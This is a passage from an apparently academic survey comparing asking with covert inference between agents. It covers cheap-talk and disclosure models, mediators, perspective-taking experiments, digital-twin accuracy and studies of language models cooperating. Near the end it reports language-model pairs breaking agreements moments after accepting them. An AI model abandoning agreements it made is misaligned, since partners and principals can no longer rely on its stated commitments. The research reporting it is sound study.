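Suppose she says "low" when θ is below some cut *x* and "high" when it is above. His best budget is the middle of the range she has indicated, which is *x*/2 or (1 + *x*)/2. The cut holds only if she is indifferent between these budgets when θ is exactly *x*, so the budget she then wants, *x* + *b*, must lie halfway between them:

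*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* at 0.1, the cut *x* is 0.3, and the budgets are 0.15 and 0.65. If the project needs 0.29, she wants 0.39, which is slightly nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she says "low". If it needs 0.31, she says "high". She can't make a finer distinction, because each range has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, and three such ranges would not fit between 0 and 1. When *b* reaches 1/4, *x* falls to 0 and he learns nothing.

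| Bias | Most statements with distinct meanings | Cuts | Client's average loss × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 15.9 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 30.8 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 60.8 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 83.3 |

This limit doesn't depend on how well the two can talk. With a bias of 0.1, the client can learn from a single message only whether the figure is below 0.3, even if he asks for three decimal places and the consultant is perfectly articulate. Research that makes agents better at asking questions will run into this limit unless it also changes what the answering side wants. When interests nearly coincide, the limit is loose, and better questions may be all that is needed.

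The consultant's bias hurts her too. Provided he sets the best budget he can, her loss on average equals his plus *b*², whatever he knows and however he learned it. If he found the true figure in her files, her loss (in thousandths) would fall from 40.8 to 10. So in this model both gain from anything that informs him, regardless of the route. This result depends on their disagreeing by a fixed amount, and it would not hold for Sally, who earned more as a manager because Rayco didn't know which task suited her.

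The client can also do better by giving up some control. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) found that the best rule a court could enforce on both sides lets the consultant choose any budget up to 1 − *b*. With a bias of 0.1, the possible arrangements compare as follows, again in thousandths.

| Arrangement | Client's average loss | Consultant's average loss |
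|---|---|---|
| No communication | 83.3 | 93.3 |
| One message | 30.8 | 40.8 |
| Best mediator, or two rounds of talk | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Consultant chooses any budget up to 0.9 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Client knows the figure | 0 | 10.0 |

A second round of conversation barely helps, but a binding limit on what the client will do with the information cuts his loss by more than two thirds.

Moreno de Barreda (2010) found in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* that an expert's statements may carry less information when the decision-maker has an imperfect observation of his own. One possible reason is that an expert whose statement gets only half the weight has to overstate twice as much to move the budget by the same amount. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* also describes settings in which better outside information harms the receiver because senders reveal less. The case for inferring first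 and asking later assumed that looking at someone's record would not change her answers, which is doubtful when interests conflict.

### When silence gives the answer

The consultant could say anything, because nobody could check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with verifiable disclosure, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied in papers published in 1981. Under fairly simple conditions, a speaker who can stay silent but can't lie ends up revealing everything, even what is unflattering.

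Suppose four kinds of factory, equally common, make parts worth 10, 20, 30 or 80 to a buyer. Each factory can show a certificate of its quality at no cost, and the buyer pays what he expects the parts to be worth. If every factory stays silent, he pays the average, 35. The best factory can get 80 by showing its certificate, so it does. The buyer then infers that a silent factory's parts are worth 10, 20 or 30, and he pays 20 for them. The factory whose parts are worth 30 therefore shows its certificate too, which lowers the price after silence to 15, and then the factory whose parts are worth 20 does the same. Only the worst factory gains nothing by showing its certificate, so the buyer pays 10 to any factory that stays silent.

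This process, called unravelling, removes much of the protection that advocates of open communication see in the freedom to decline to answer. A factory may refuse to answer a checkable question, but the buyer treats the refusal as the worst possible answer. He needs some skill at inference to do this, because nobody has told him that the parts are bad.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. If a certificate costs 7, the factory at 20 would keep 13 by disclosing, less than the 15 it gets by staying silent. Unravelling also stops early if the buyer is unsure what a factory can prove. Suppose half the factories of each kind have no certificate, and the buyer can't tell which. The factories at 30 and 80 disclose if they can, but some of them can't, so a silent factory gets about 28. The factories at 10 and 20 then stay silent, because the buyer can't tell them apart from better factories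 that have no certificate.

Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which answers are flattering. Rayco had no such ranking of Sally's two tasks, so it could infer nothing from her silence. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like hers, in which the informed party would rather the other side not know the facts. It finds that being able to prove the facts can leave that party worse off in some equilibria. Suppose Sally could prove which task was efficient, and Rayco took silence to mean task 1. She would then prove task 2 whenever that was true, and would earn 2 whichever task was efficient, instead of the 3 she got as a manager.

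People don't fully work out what silence implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which senders decided whether to disclose a fact to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. In practice, then, senders keep some freedom to decline, but this harms receivers who trust too much. Senders would lose that freedom if they faced agents trained to draw the right conclusion from silence.

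### Making honesty pay

Mechanism designers write rules under which telling the truth is in each party's interest. For example, in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying may also help honest disclosure more than deception.

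Trusted hardware lets the listener check a claim, so unravelling follows. Reputation penalises a lie later, while a norm against lying penalises it at once, through guilt or disapproval. A small change to the consultant's problem shows how an immediate penalty can work. Suppose a lie reduces her payoff by *k* times the square of the overstatement. If she overstates every figure by *b*/*k*, and the client subtracts the same amount, neither can do better by changing strategy. With *b* at 0.1 and *k* at 2, all her figures are 0.05 too high, but the client still learns the true figure exactly.

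This solution needs a scale with no upper limit, since a consultant near the top of a bounded scale would have no room to exaggerate. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Navin Kartik and colleagues with the same feature, in which speakers can reveal everything if lying carries a penalty and their possible reports are unbounded. A norm against lying can therefore make speech fully informative without making it literally true. But the client has to know the consultant's bias and how much she minds lying, so he still needs a good model of her.

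*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) shows that binding a speaker in advance to a policy on what she will report can make her more or less informative, depending on whether anyone can verify her claims. If nobody can, the commitment makes her easier to believe. If she can prove her claims, unravelling would otherwise force her to disclose nearly everything, and the commitment lets her hold some of it back. The experimental subjects responded broadly as the theory predicts, though not all of them did.

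### A mediator who keeps secrets

A go-between can help even if he knows less than either side and can't enforce anything. The economist Roger Myerson illustrated this with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in just one of two possible situations, so if it arrives, the receiver knows which situation he is in. If it doesn't, he can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This doubt makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would have been useless, and both players gain. Goltsman and colleagues likewise find that a mediator between the consultant and her client must add some randomness to help, because one who only passed on or censored her message would do nothing she couldn't do herself.

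Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a mediator on students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Two players dispute 100 points, and each privately knows whether she is strong or weak. If they fight, the prize shrinks to 70. A strong player takes all of it from a weak one, and equals split it. Each player sends the mediator, a computer, a confidential report of her strength. When the two types are equally likely, the program that theory recommends is this:

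| Reports | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one with probability 5/8, otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | 50 each with probability 1/2, otherwise none, and they fight |

If everyone else is honest, a weak player who tells the truth expects 50 against a weak opponent and 37.5 against a strong one, or 43.75 on average. If she claims to be strong, she expects 62.5 against a weak opponent but 25 against a strong one, because half the time the mediator walks out and she loses the fight. That is also 43.75 on average, so she gains nothing by lying. The mediator has to be willing to let some disputes end in a fight, or every weak player would claim to be strong.

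A strong player who hears the mediator propose "50 each" can't tell whether her opponent is strong or weak. The chance that her opponent is weak is 3/7, so a fight is worth 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, and she has no reason to refuse the offer. The mediator prevents some fights by not revealing her opponent's strength. If the two had talked directly, she would have known when her opponent was weak and would have insisted on more.

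Mediation made the students more honest. When players were equally likely to be strong or weak, 57% of weak players admitted weakness to the mediator, against 31% when they wrote to each other. When only a third of players were strong, the figures were 64% and 30%. But the disputes ended peacefully no more often than with direct communication, although in theory 87.5% and 78% of them could have.

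Part of the failure occurs because dishonesty by some players gives others a slight incentive to fight. If a fifth of weak players falsely claim to be strong, a strong player who hears "50 each" is a little more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and a fight is worth 50.6 points to her. Rejecting the offer therefore gains her only 0.6 points but destroys 30. Casella and colleagues found that players' departures from the theory generally made little difference to their own payoffs, but such departures can produce a lot of conflict. Making communication more honest is evidently not enough to secure cooperation when the arrangement needs nearly everyone to be honest.

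### Disclosure on conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes a way to do without a mediator. Each side discloses its private information only if the other has committed to use it in an agreed way. The motivating example is a war that neither side wants.

Two countries, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. Suppose B is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight. A strong B would get 0.7 from fighting, so it accepts no less, while a weak B accepts 0.3. If A offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3 for certain. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when B is weak and gets 0.1 from a war when B is strong, which averages 0.4. A therefore offers 0.3, which leads to war if B is strong.

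B could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover the weak point in its defences. A doesn't attack that point now because it would have to guess between two places, and a wrong guess would leave A much worse off. If A knew the place, it would attack. Suppose the attack would reduce B's payoff by 0.3. A strong B that let in inspectors would then end up with 0.4 instead of 0.7, so it refuses and fights. Unravelling fails here, even though disclosing wouldn't itself reduce B's payoff and everyone knows that B could disclose, because B can't prove its strength without revealing its weak point.

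The two countries can avoid war if each hands its decisions to a computer program that can read the other's. B's program admits the inspectors only if A's program will leave the weak point alone and offer B 0.75 if B is strong and 0.35 if B is weak. A's program does so only if B's admits the inspectors. A then averages 0.45 instead of 0.4, and B gets 0.05 more whether it is strong or weak. A weak B can't pose as a strong one, because the inspectors would see that it is weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure if the others set out to punish it.

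The conditions are circular because each program's choice depends on the other's. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each program simulate the other, with a small probability at each step that it cooperates without simulating further. The chain of simulations eventually ends at such a step, and every earlier step then cooperates in response. This makes the programs slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1%, cheating can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

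A program that reads another's code might also learn its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only the agreed decisions. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side's program refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Each side would still have to show that the code it submitted governs what it does. Developers would have to build compatible programs, and the parties would have to agree on which of many acceptable bargains to aim for. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no human institution or AI system was transparent enough for their scheme, which they offered as an ideal to work towards.

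### What these devices have to work with

An advocate of open communication can claim that much of this supports their view. The argument from accountability holds that a community can enforce only what its members have declared, and it also applies to mediators and norms. A mediator can do nothing until the parties report to him, and a community can't use a norm against lying to discipline someone who has said nothing.

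The argument is weaker for devices that rely on checking. Inspectors look for themselves, and DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs learn about each other by simulation. Both methods are close to what a covert observer does, except that the target knows about the observation and has set its terms. This is a reason to favour observation by agreement as well as talk, but not persuasive speech that nobody can check. Easy verification also harms some people, because it puts pressure on everyone to answer, including those whose secrets would harm nobody.

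None of these devices constrains a covert observer, because nobody can attach conditions to an inference they don't know about. If A had satellites good enough to find the weak point and measure B's army, it would not need inspectors or have to promise B anything for letting them in.

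## Which route gives the more accurate understanding?

Satellites would spare A from bargaining with B only if they gave A a correct picture of B's army. Likewise, anyone who infers what others think instead of asking them depends on the inference being right. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how accurately people and machines make such inferences, but few of their experiments directly compare inference with talk.

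### Imagining another person's point of view

People are often advised to put themselves in the other person's shoes. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments testing whether this helps people judge what others think or feel. In different experiments, participants tried to read emotions from photographs of eyes and faces, tell genuine smiles from fake ones, spot liars, or predict what a stranger or their own partner would like. The researchers told some participants to adopt the other person's perspective and gave a control group no such instruction. When they described such tests to 336 people online, 68% expected the instruction to improve accuracy.

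Across 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, participants who took the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations. In some tests they relied less on their own views, but that doesn't guarantee a better guess. Spouses often agree, for example, so a woman who assumes that her husband shares her opinions will often be right, even though she is biased. In an earlier study that Eyal and colleagues cite, married people would have predicted each other's opinions more accurately if they had assumed complete agreement.

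Imagining another person's perspective can also make a mistaken view of them more influential. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley describes an experiment in which four people represented rival fishing groups, talked for 25 minutes about how to share a limited stock, and then decided how much to catch. Those who first considered what each of the others would think fair became more distrustful and more selfish. People in such conflicts tend to overestimate how selfish the other side is, and thinking carefully about an opponent they believe is selfish gives them more reason to take as much as they can.

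### Asking a partner

The last of the 25 experiments added the option of asking. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. In each couple, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. A control group used whatever strategy they liked. A second group spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The remaining predictors spent five minutes asking their partner about either all the statements or half of them. They discussed the statements in words, so they still had to convert the remarks they remembered into numerical ratings.

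| What the predictor did | Exact hits out of 20 | Mean error (points) | Correlation with the partner's answers | Confidence (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy (control) | 4.90 | 1.46 | 0.50 | 7.30 |
| Imagined the partner's perspective | 3.95 | 1.71 | 0.39 | 7.05 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 7.00 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 1.21 | 0.66 | 6.65 |
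| Asked about every statement | 8.60 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 7.55 |

Asking about every statement cut the mean error by 40%, but confidence ratings did not differ significantly between groups. All the groups were far too confident. Predictors who only imagined the partner's day thought they got 13.5 answers exactly right, and those who asked about every statement thought they got 14.8.

Asking helped only with the statements that the couple discussed. A mean error of 0.88 on the discussed half of the list and 1.46 on the other half would average 1.17 overall, close to what the two half-list groups achieved. The list made it unusually hard to use answers about some statements to predict answers about others, because its designer had picked statements on which people's opinions are unrelated. One answer should be more useful for predicting others when opinions are related.

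These conditions favoured asking, because the partners were cooperative, had no reason to lie, and what they later wrote on the form counted as the truth. Someone who deceives herself about her opinions would give the same mistaken answer in conversation and on the form, and a partner who repeated it would be marked correct. The conversation may also have changed opinions, since couples who discussed the whole list afterwards reported more similar views than couples in the control group.

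The experiment also doesn't test covert inference in general, because predictors in the control group were already making inferences from ten years of living and talking together. Five minutes of deliberate imagining gave the second group no new information. Eyal and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on new information, and one study they cite shows that this information needn't come from asking. In that study, participants guessed a stranger's emotional reactions to a series of pictures, and those who saw the pictures did much better than those who watched the stranger's face.

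### When people would rather guess

*The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (Damen, Pollmann and Grassow, 2021) adapted the couples experiment for 160 pairs of friends on video calls. Predictors who had to ask about the 21 statements were off by 0.86 points on average, and those who could not ask were off by 1.35. Both figures are close to those for couples.

Other predictors had five minutes and could choose whether to ask. Only 12.5% asked about every statement, and 30% asked about none. When one friend offered to give an opinion, the predictor answered "I think you would agree" and moved on. Predictors who were more confident at the start asked about fewer statements, though they were no more accurate. Half of the predictors in this group had first heard that asking is the best strategy, but this made no significant difference to how much they asked.

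Two other experiments by the same team show that asking doesn't always help. In one, students predicted how happy a stranger would be with various ways of splitting money between them. Only 12 of the 46 students asked the stranger anything, and they did no better than the rest. Most people feel much the same about getting less money than someone else, so the students could rely on their own reactions. In the other, participants guessed what a stranger thought various products cost. Some could ask about the products but not directly about the price, so they still had a good deal to infer. Participants who couldn't ask were off by 37 euros on average. Those who could choose whether to ask were off by 29, a significant improvement, but those who had to ask about every product were off by 32, which was not significantly better than not asking.

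### Machines that know a person's history

Computers can draw on more evidence than a spouse remembers, but they are not yet very good at judging individuals. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports a meta-analysis of studies of social media users, in which predictions from online activity correlated with five personality traits at between 0.29 and 0.40. The studies mostly treated people's own questionnaire answers as the truth, so they could show at best that inference comes close to what people would have said if asked.

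Newer work uses "digital twins", language models that are given a lot of information about a person and predict how she would respond to something new. Most of that information comes from surveys and interviews that she agreed to. Twins are therefore better evidence of how far a machine can generalize from what people have told it than of what it could learn by watching them secretly.

A long conversation does seem to help predict a person's answers to new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an experiment by Joon Sung Park and others in which an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. A model then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey. The researchers divided its accuracy by how consistently each person repeated her own answers two weeks later, so a score of 1 would mean that the model predicted her answers as accurately as she reproduced them.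 With the interview alone it scored 0.83, against 0.74 when it knew only demographic facts such as age and sex. On economic games, in which people make decisions instead of stating opinions, it scored 0.66.

Another set of twins had access to more than 500 answers per person. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), they reached 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of what people's own earlier answers achieved, which implies that those earlier answers were only about 82% accurate. Even with 500 answers available, inferring the answer to one more question was about ten points less accurate than having asked it earlier.

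Scores like these can overstate how well a model understands individuals. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given rich personal data scored 0.748 for accuracy, and those given only demographics scored 0.746. Always guessing the middle of the scale would score 0.75 on this measure if the true answers were spread evenly. The twins with rich data tracked differences between individuals better, but still only modestly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise finds that models inferring personality from people's writing often stay close to the population average, with GPT-4 the most convincing exception.

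Selecting the right evidence may help more than collecting more of it. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that when a small model received a summary of the parts of a person's survey relevant to each question, instead of the full survey, its exact accuracy rose from 57% to 62% in one test and from 56% to 63% in the other.

### Predicting a partner at work

An agent also needs to know what its partner is about to do. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, gave pairs of agents 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes, such as moving plates to the kitchen. One agent played a human and the other a robot, and a language model planned the actions of each. The researchers varied whether the agents could see what the other was doing when they were in the same room, whether they pooled their knowledge of where objects were,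 and whether each had to predict the other's next action before choosing its own. They tried every combination with four models. The results for DeepSeek V3.2, which completed the most tasks, were these:

| What the agents had | Tasks completed, no prediction | Tasks completed, with prediction | Simulated time steps, no prediction | Wasted effort, no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.3% | 75.2% | 3,857 | 38.2% |
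| Pooled knowledge of objects | 82.2% | 75.6% | 2,951 | 34.8% |
| Sight of the partner | 83.6% | 78.4% | 3,112 | 28.1% |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% | 2,794 | 27.5% |

Pooling knowledge mainly saved time, cutting the number of steps by up to 25% for one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for all four models. Having to predict the partner lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points in 15 of 16 comparisons. The difference in the remaining comparison was too small to mean much.

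Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two Llama models in the study predicted the wrong type of next action more than half the time. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent may leave a chore undone because it wrongly expects its partner to do it. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. As its robot got better at naming what its partner was doing or would do next, from 28% to 49% correct, the loss from prediction shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. The harm thus seems to come from acting on poor predictions, and stronger models might make better ones. However, the researchers ran each combination only once, and some of the effect may be due to the longer prompt that the instruction to predict created.

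These agents shared what they perceived but never their intentions or plans, so the study tests prediction better than it tests communication. The pooled knowledge wasn't communication in Grice's sense, because it appeared in an agent's records with no sign that it came from the partner. This may have mattered to the weakest model, whose success rate fell from 60.9% to 54.3% when it had pooled knowledge but couldn't see its partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell which changes in the house its partner had made, and propose labelling shared observations with their source. Nobody has tested in this setting whether stating an intention, such as "I'll take the plates", would have worked better than any of these arrangements.

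### Questions without an answer yet

Asking can fail even when the other person is honest and willing, because she may not have formed a preference. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of product feature. A shopper can usually say what price she wants to pay. She may not know which neckline she likes until she sees some examples, and she can't choose between viscose and lyocell until someone explains the difference.

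Researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues then had five language models act as shopping assistants for simulated users modelled on real people's purchases and ratings. After up to five turns of conversation, no model had recovered more than 54% of a user's preferences on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led users to the right item 94.3% of the time when it knew all their preferences from the start, but only 27.6% when it had to find them out by talking. The scores were low partly because the study was designed so that a simulated user couldn't form certain preferences until the assistant did the right thing, and real shoppers may be less rigid.

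Two of the models did not perform significantly better when the researchers gave them users' past ratings, from which they could covertly infer preferences. But when the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, which mentioned features the user hadn't thought about, it recovered 61% of preferences instead of 44%. None of the models had regularly explained technical features. So although asking questions failed, other kinds of open communication worked better than covert inference.

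*ACCORD* (2026) found a similar gap. Its simulated shoppers had some preferences they hadn't mentioned and others that arose only when the assistant brought up a feature, such as carbon-fibre plates in running shoes. With a standard prompt, five models satisfied 71% to 80% of the essential preferences that users already had but hadn't mentioned, but only 9% to 23% of those that had yet to arise.

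Accuracy has no obvious meaning in such cases. Until someone mentions carbon-fibre plates, the shopper has no opinion about them for an assistant to get right. But she may be someone who would want them, and a person who knows her well might predict this before she could say so. Inference could in principle be more accurate than asking here, though it was not for the models with access to past ratings.

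### What people know about their own motives

People may also be wrong about why they act as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their behaviour, so they explain it much as an outsider would, using common ideas about what makes people do things.

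Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that many such experiments were unfair because they tested people on differences only the experimenter could see. A shopper who chooses once can't know that shoppers in general tend to choose the right-hand pair. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what it is about and when people give it. People can say fairly reliably what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but they are less accurate when they explain their behaviour afterwards.

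Both replies narrow the original claim without refuting it. Someone who records many choices can still discover an influence that no chooser would mention, so inference has an advantage in explaining why people behave as they do. It has less of an advantage in finding out what they want or intend to do. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own feelings, evaluations and plans better than observers do, and knowing these is often enough for two agents to cooperate. For example, a hunter needs to know whether her companion will go for the stag, but she usually does not need to know why he decided to.

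### When each route does better

Asking is more accurate than inference when the other person has already formed the answer, can put it into words and has no reason to mislead. Its advantage is greatest when the asker needs one specific answer that little else would reveal, as with the couples' unrelated opinions. If the person hasn't formed a preference, showing and explaining work better than questioning or guessing.

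Inference does better than asking on causes that people can't observe in themselves, and it can be as accurate as asking when people are so alike that the observer's own reaction is a good guide. It is most reliable when the observer can see what the other person is responding to. An observer with only a face or a vague idea of the other side's character to go on is likely to judge badly without noticing, since confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among both couples and friends.

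None of these experiments gave the person answering a reason to lie. In Crawford and Sobel's example of a biased consultant, the more her interests diverge from her client's, the less accurate his own inferences from her files have to be to beat what she tells him. On the budget scale from 0 to 1, a bias of 0.01 leaves him with a typical error (the square root of his average loss) of only about 0.06, so his inferences would have to be very precise to do better than listening. A bias of 0.2 leaves him with an error of 0.25, not much better than the 0.29 he would get with no information.

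## Does talk produce cooperation, and are declared intentions kept?

A conversation that conveys few facts can still be useful, because it may make both sides more willing to cooperate. Researchers have tested this on people since the late 1950s, mostly in social dilemmas, which are games where each player does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all of them do. More recently, they have tested language models in similar situations. Talk can help models cooperate too, but they sometimes abandon a plan moments after agreeing to it.

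### How much talk helps people

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, a 1995 review by David Sally, combined 35 years of experiments. The chance to meet and talk raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points on average. In theory, talk should make no difference to selfish players in a dilemma played only once.

In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations overall, by 1.21 when people talked face to face and by 0.46 when they exchanged written messages. If cooperation follows a normal curve, the average person who could talk face to face cooperated more than about 89% of those who couldn't communicate, compared with about 68% for written messages. The effect was stronger in larger groups.

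People can make the same promise in writing as in speech, so some of the benefit of meeting probably comes from something other than the words, such as no longer being anonymous. AI agents mostly exchange text, so if human results apply to them at all, the smaller figure is the better guide to what they might gain.

### Why people keep their word

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used a two-player game to study promises. An earlier version of the paper, *Promises & Partnership*, compares the players to a principal and an agent who agree on a wage and on a level of effort that the principal can't observe. If the principal stays out, both get 5. If she goes in and the agent shirks, he gets 14 and she gets 0. If he makes an effort, he gets 10, and she gets 12 with probability 5/6 and otherwise nothing. So if she gets nothing, she can't be sure that he shirked.

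If the principal went in and the agent made the effort, both would average 10. But a selfish agent would shirk, and a principal who expected this would stay out. When agents first sent principals a message promising to make the effort, players in both roles made the cooperative choice more than twice as often.

Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt. Suppose an agent loses half a point of satisfaction for every point by which he disappoints the principal. If he thinks she is 60% sure that he will make an effort, she expects 6 points, and shirking brings him 3 points of guilt, less than the 4 points he gains. If he thinks his promise has made her 90% sure, she expects 9, and shirking brings him 4.5 points of guilt, so he does better by keeping his word. The promise works because he believes that she believes it, so this explanation relies on theory of mind.

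Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, tested whether people keep promises only because their partners expect them to. After participants exchanged messages, he gave some of them a new partner, whose hopes might have been raised by someone else's promise. He found that partners' expectations could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people also care about keeping their own promises for its own sake.

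Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, found a similar result in an experiment that delivered only half of the messages. People who had written a promise were more likely to prove trustworthy than people who hadn't, even when their message never arrived. This is weaker evidence, since trustworthy people may be more inclined to make promises.

How people make a promise also matters. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let agents send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and behaviour was much the same as when nobody could send messages. Freely written promises had increased cooperation, perhaps because of the effort or the personal tone. Developers therefore can't count on a standard "I commit" signal in a communication protocol to work like a promise between people. An AI agent may also lack the guilt or the attachment to its own word that makes people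 keep unenforceable promises.

### Dividing resources with and without talk

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of language models play four rounds of a game in which they shared a supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each model had private projects that needed particular combinations, for example three units of wood and two of stone for 50 points. Each could send up to five messages before both simultaneously decided what to buy. If their combined requests exceeded the supply of any resource, neither got anything.

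The researchers varied how compatible the projects were, which they measured by dividing the highest total the pair could reach by the sum of what each could earn with the supply to itself. A ratio of 1 means both can have everything they want, and 0.5 means even the best plan gives them only half of that sum. Joint efficiency is the pair's total as a share of the best possible total. The results, published in May 2026, cover Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

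| Compatibility of goals | Joint efficiency, no talk | Joint efficiency, with talk | Rounds within supply, no talk | Rounds within supply, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong conflict) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 (fully compatible) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talk helped even when the goals were fully compatible, because each model often had several equally good plans and some combinations exceeded the supply. It helped most under strong conflict, although cheap talk usually works better the more closely interests align. The models still had a strong common interest in not asking for too much in total, so even a selfish player had good reason to say roughly what it would take.

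Yao and colleagues used only problems that every model could solve alone, at the first attempt, when it had all the information. Even so, pairs that talked found the best joint plan in only 33% of rounds under strong conflict and 70% when goals were compatible.

### Four ways to lose common ground

Yao and colleagues trace the shortfall to four failures of grounding, the process by which people in a conversation make sure they have understood each other well enough for their purpose.

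One obstacle to coordination is a lack of shared history. When researchers wiped one partner's memory after each round, the share of rounds with the best joint plan fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini. The share rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have needed the history less because it tended to use all the messages it was allowed.

A history of earlier rounds can also make a pair do worse, because models tend to stick to early proposals. In games that kept the same projects throughout, pairs left their plan unchanged in 29% of the rounds where they had stayed within the supply but could have done better. They also sometimes accepted the first offer before either side had said what it needed.

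A third failure is splitting resources equally out of habit. Pairs did this in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those splits were worse than an available unequal one. An equal split can leave both sides with half of what each project requires, even though it looks fair.

The fourth failure is losing track of who agreed to what. Sometimes a model proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the model then worked out its purchases as if the conversation hadn't happened. In other cases it abandoned the split for a more profitable option. A language model acting as judge found abandoned agreements in 41.7% of the rounds where the pair exceeded the supply. Forgetting and cheating look the same to the partner, but a reminder of the agreement might fix forgetting, while cheating calls for a penalty.

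### Showing each side the other's projects

In 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, Yao and colleagues told both models everything about each other's projects and let them talk as before. If missing information were the main obstacle, this should have removed it.

| | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds exceeding the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
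| Rounds with the best joint plan | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with a wasteful equal split | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Improvable plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds where a model misjudged its partner | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

(The last two rows rely on the judge model, whose labels agreed only moderately with people's.)

Seeing the projects almost eliminated misunderstandings about the partner and made the pairs somewhat more efficient. But they didn't find the best plan more often, and they broke almost as many agreements. They also became more likely to stick with an early plan. Missing information was therefore an obstacle, but a smaller one than failing to improve plans and carry them out.

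The test also bears on covert inference, because it gave each model what a perfect observer might have worked out about its partner's projects. Even with this information, models had partners that broke their agreements. However, the researchers didn't run the game with visible projects and no talk, so the results don't show how far that knowledge could replace conversation. In a small additional test of 12 games, models that also saw each other's reward functions found the best plan in 64.6% of rounds, which suggests that knowing a partner's incentives may matter too.

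### Programmers who talk but don't listen

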